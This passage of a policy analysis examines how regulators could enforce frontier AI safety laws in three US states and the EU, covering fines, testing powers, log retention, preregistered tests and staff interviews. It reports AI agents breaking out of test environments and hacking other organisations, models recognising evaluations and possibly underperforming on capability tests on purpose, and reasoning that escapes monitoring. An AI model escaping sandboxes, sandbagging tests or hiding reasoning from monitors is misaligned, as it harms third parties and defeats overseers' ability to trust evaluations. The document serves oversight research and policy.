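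Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between verifying a company's claims and evaluating its practices against outside standards. Legislators could require verification now and add evaluation as standards develop. Companies would need to make their claims specific enough to check, and an auditor could at least report when they had not. Anthropic's June proposal would go a little further by having the evaluator publish a view on how rigorous the company's risk report is, whether its redactions were justified, and whether the evaluator disagrees with its conclusions. That would make an informed outside opinion about adequacy public before anyone has agreed on what counts as adequate.

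## Establishing whether a developer complied

An outside assessor can report that a company broke its promises, but only a public authority can fine it. That authority is the attorney general in each of the three states and the European Commission in the EU. These authorities have used their powers very little so far, and apparently never over a biological test.

### Fines

| Place | Enforcer | Maximum fine | When |
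| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | First duties from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since August 2, 2026 |

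The Illinois figures come from Levi and colleagues, and the European ones from PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. New York's governor announced the state's figures in December 2025, when she settled the law's final terms with the legislature. California's maximum was $10 million until a late round of amendments changed it, as listed in an analysis by the California Legislature.

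California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is low compared with the cost of testing. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, so if Larkfield promised a trial like that and skipped it, it would save nearly twice the maximum fine. If it skipped four trials and published four reports stating that it had run them, a court could count eight violations, one for each skipped trial and each false statement. The maximum would then be $8 million, slightly more than the $7.6 million saved. The court might well count fewer violations, because the act doesn't define a violation, and the fine also has to reflect how serious each violation was. On Illinois's scale, the maximum fine for the same eight violations would be $22 million.

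The EU's two limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which is enough to make skipping a trial a very poor financial decision.

California's penalty clause also has a gap because it covers only large developers, while some of the law's duties apply to every frontier developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If Larkfield took in $450 million last year and lied about its uplift trial, it would break the law, but SB 53 would provide no fine, so the attorney general would have to find another statute. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

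The state penalties mainly cover missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and broken promises. Only the EU rules clearly let an enforcer fine a company for inadequate precautions, because the AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks as well as document them.

An attorney general also has to learn of a problem before investigating it. Members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is only required to review reports from developers. From January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature a yearly anonymised summary of reports from covered employees, which should give a first idea of how often staff report problems.

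### The Commission's power to test a model

None of the state laws gives an official the right to test a model, but the European Commission has had that right since August. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the right works, and entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can order a company to provide whatever access an evaluation needs, including the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company's employees have. The company must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. For biology, this presumably means the Commission could ask for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which SecureBio did not get for GPT-5.5.

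The Commission can require the company to switch off logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train its next model on them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. SecureBio, which perhaps has the most relevant experience, would start at a disadvantage because it has tested models for OpenAI and is one of Anthropic's evaluators. The rule doesn't exclude such experts automatically, and the Commission can also appoint members of its own scientific panel. But it may have trouble finding biologists who know how to test frontier models and haven't recently worked for a company that makes them.

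In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health or another public interest, and initial evidence that the company broke the AI Act. This is the closest any of the four sets of rules comes to a veto. The power would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to decide on a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, so a company that left out the size of its trial could have its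 case reopened.

Companies that haven't signed the code of practice, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply. Kodama and Chen quote the guidelines in which the Commission warns that such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Disputes so far

The main European case concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed this summer. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

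According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But the AI Act exempts research activities, and Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The case is about hacking, but the answer also matters for biology, because companies do most of their biological testing before release and keep model versions without refusals in-house. If the exemption covers that work, the Commission may be unable to act on a badly run biological test until the model is on the market.

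California has gone further by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. That case isn't about biology either.

A second dispute involved no legal duty, because British testing is voluntary. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without first sending it to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never skipped the institute before. The institute did test the next model in the series, Mythos 5.2, before its release. The dispute was about access, but a government test of Mythos 5.1 would have been especially useful because Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was below its higher biological threshold.

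In 2025, critics accused xAI of opaque safety testing and of failing to report publicly after its chatbot Grok was taken offline for producing antisemitic content. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) cites this as an example of the behaviour that SB 53 was meant to change. No US law required a safety report at the time. SB 53 now requires one with each new frontier model, and xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU code. But SB 53 would still not require an incident report for a case like Grok's, because it fits none of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

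In these cases, people argued much more about whether a rule applied than about what had happened. A dispute over a biological threshold would be harder to resolve because an enforcer would also have to judge whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion.

### Tracing one claim back to its evidence

Suppose an official wants to check Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. The official would start with that conclusion and work back to the tests.

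| Step | What there is to check | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | The argument that four weaknesses keep the model below the threshold | Agree or disagree; this is a matter of judgement |
| Scores | Benchmark results, experts' ratings and graders' marks | Repeat the benchmarks if given access; only inspect the ratings and marks |
| Transcripts | Records of test runs and of the experts' sessions | Inspect only |
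| Test questions | Benchmark questions, design tasks and the experts' scenarios | Reuse the benchmark questions and tasks if the owner agrees; only inspect the scenarios |
| Model version | The weights, filters and settings in each test | Inspect only |
| Efforts to draw out ability | Instructions, software, number of attempts and extra training | Repeat with full access; whether they were enough is a matter of judgement |

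The official would first have to establish which version of the threshold for novel weapons applied, because Anthropic revised it shortly before this decision. A reviewer can then test the reasoning without seeing any other evidence, as Jurkovic and colleagues did for a different part of Anthropic's August risk report. A reviewer working this way can find gaps in the argument but can't tell whether its numbers are wrong.

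To reproduce a benchmark score, the official would need the questions, the model and the exact testing method. A change of method reversed the ranking of two of Anthropic's models on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts' ratings can't be reproduced, because a biologist can form a first impression of a model only once. A new panel could rate the model, but its ratings wouldn't show whether Anthropic had reported the first panel's ratings correctly.

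The transcripts would show what the scores don't, such as whether the model failed a question because it lacked knowledge, refused to answer, or had a broken tool. They may become less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. An inspector who reads a biology transcript from such a model may see a correct design but learn little about how the model reached it.

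The model version is a bigger problem for this claim. The public can use only Fable 5.1, whose filters block much of the relevant biology. Anthropic's experts generally used an earlier version that hadn't had refusal training. An official who tested the final Mythos 5.1 might get better or worse results than the experts even if neither side made a mistake. Checking the experts' results would require the version they used, so somebody would have to have kept it.

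Outside testers can disprove Anthropic's claim that a model can't do something simply by getting the model to do it. If they also fail, the claim is only somewhat more likely to be true.

The public can repeat almost nothing here. The Commission could repeat the benchmarks, try harder to draw out the model's ability, and inspect most of the rest. It would still have to decide whether the four weaknesses justify placing the model below the threshold.

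### What full access can't settle

Suppose a model fails a task n times in a row, and the attempts are independent. The highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with those failures (at 95% confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures, the true success rate could still be almost 14%. After 300 failures, it could be about 1%, and someone who can try 50 times at that rate has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also covers only the instructions and software that the testers used. An attacker with a better tool might succeed much more often, and running more tests without that tool would not reveal this.

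Other researchers can't repeat secret tests, so when two institutes disagree, readers have no good way to tell which is right. A secret test is more useful for comparing models, provided the same people run it the same way each time, because a faulty question affects every model's score.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That doesn't mean the model believed it was, and the test didn't measure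 biological knowledge.

Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness in its own audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, using tools that read signals inside the model. In 43% of transcripts, the signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because without that estimate a reader can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

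Whether a model recognises that it is being tested may not matter much for a virology exam, since the questions are obviously exam questions and models have scored well on them anyway. It matters more for tests of safeguards, because a model that refuses hazardous requests when it suspects a test might be more helpful to a real user. A model that recognised a capability test could also deliberately do badly on it, which would make a low score less reassuring. Testers could estimate the size of the effect by giving a model the same tasks twice, once as an exam and once as ordinary work. This would roughly double the number of runs, and it works only if the model doesn't realise that the second version is also a test.

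### Keeping a record of the tested version

The easiest improvement would be a fixed record of which model the company used in each test. The company can calculate a hash of the model's weights, which is a short code derived from the file. Changing a single parameter produces a different code, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same code. The company would send the code to the regulator on the day of the test. An inspector could later recalculate it from the stored weights and check whether the two codes match.

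Comparing hashes would immediately reveal Larkfield's extra month of training, but it would also flag a trivial correction, because a hash shows only that something changed, not whether the change matters. The company would also need to record its filters and settings, which can change while the model's name and weights stay the same.

The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing them costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices. Protecting them costs more, because a stored version without refusals is an attractive target for theft.

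### Keeping the logs

SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep the test transcripts behind those documents. Illinois requires companies to keep audit reports for the life of the model plus five years. The Commission can have up to ten years to impose a fine, so ten years would be a sensible period for keeping records of the tests behind a release decision.

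Anthropic's search for break-outs shows why old transcripts are valuable. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found some relevant files that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the search found nothing else as serious.

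These were hacking tests, but a company could search its biological tests in the same way. Anthropic could correct its account seven months after the incident only because it had kept the records. It found the missing files because it was preparing to show them to someone else, which is a reason for outsiders to request records even if they don't read every page. A regulator might reasonably want a different company's model to do the review.

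If each transcript averaged 50 kilobytes, all 481 million would take up about 24 terabytes and cost several thousand dollars a year to store. Securing them would cost more, because transcripts of good biological tests contain dangerous answers. Test logs raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations, so legislators could require companies to keep them without first settling the argument over zero data retention.

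### Registering plans before testing

A company could file a dated plan with a regulator before it starts testing. The plan would list the model, the tests, the number of participants and the result that would change the company's decision. Larkfield would have had to state in advance that its trial would have 24 participants, and a statistician at the regulator could have told it that this was too few.

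The plan would also expose missing results. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. With a register, a reader could see that a company had planned four tests and reported three. Companies might then try out tests in private and register only the ones they expected to pass, so the duty would have to cover every test that informs a release decision.

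Writing a plan might take a few days, and much of it could be reused for the next model. The main drawback is that companies would have less freedom to change a test that turned out to be flawed. But a registered plan can still allow changes. Hong and colleagues lowered a pass mark after registering their trial, and because they reported the change, readers can decide whether it was fair.

### Sealed tests and random retests

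A government institute could write a biology test, keep it secret and run it on every company's models. Companies couldn't train on the questions, and officials could compare the scores. METR estimated that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million to develop, which gives a rough idea of the price. The institute would have to keep writing new questions as models improved or old questions leaked.

A test is hard to keep secret if the model runs on the company's computers, which can log the questions. The Commission can order the company to switch off its logs, but state officials have no equivalent power under these laws. Using the test to justify a fine could also reveal part of it, because the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's unredacted file under strict confidentiality, although the Commission can withhold its own internal documents. The institute could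 let a few independent virologists check the test for faulty questions on its premises, which would be a reasonable substitute for publishing it.

Random retests would cost much less. Running the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test ten times would take about 16 million tokens if each answer needs 5,000. That would cost about $400 at $25 per million tokens, so nearly all the expense would be staff. If an authority retested one release in five at random, a company that exaggerated its scores on all eight of its releases in a year would have an 83% chance of at least one retest (1 − 0.8^8).

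A retest would catch a false score or an unreported change, but not a weak test that the company had reported honestly. Retesting also wouldn't work for laboratory trials, which are too slow and expensive to repeat at random. A low chance of detection deters a company only if the fine is large. With a one in five chance of paying California's $1 million fine, the expected cost of a violation is $200,000.

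### Interviewing staff

Some facts won't appear in any file. An engineer may remember that an early version did much better on a test, or that a manager decided to stop a trial when the results looked bad. Brundage and colleagues say auditors' access should include staff interviews. An investigator could compare several people's accounts with the logs and the registered plan.

Interviewing staff would take little time, perhaps a few weeks of work for the investigator and an hour or two for each person interviewed. Getting honest answers is harder when the employer chose the auditor and may have a lawyer in the room. Anonymous interviews would help, though in a biology team of six people a manager could probably guess who said what.

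SB 53's special protection doesn't clearly help them either, because private auditors aren't on its list of people to whom an employee can safely report. If a Larkfield biologist told an auditor that the trial was too small and then lost her job, she might have no claim under that section. She would have had one if she had reasonably feared a catastrophe and told the attorney general the same thing. Legislators could fix this by adding auditors to the list, with almost no downside.
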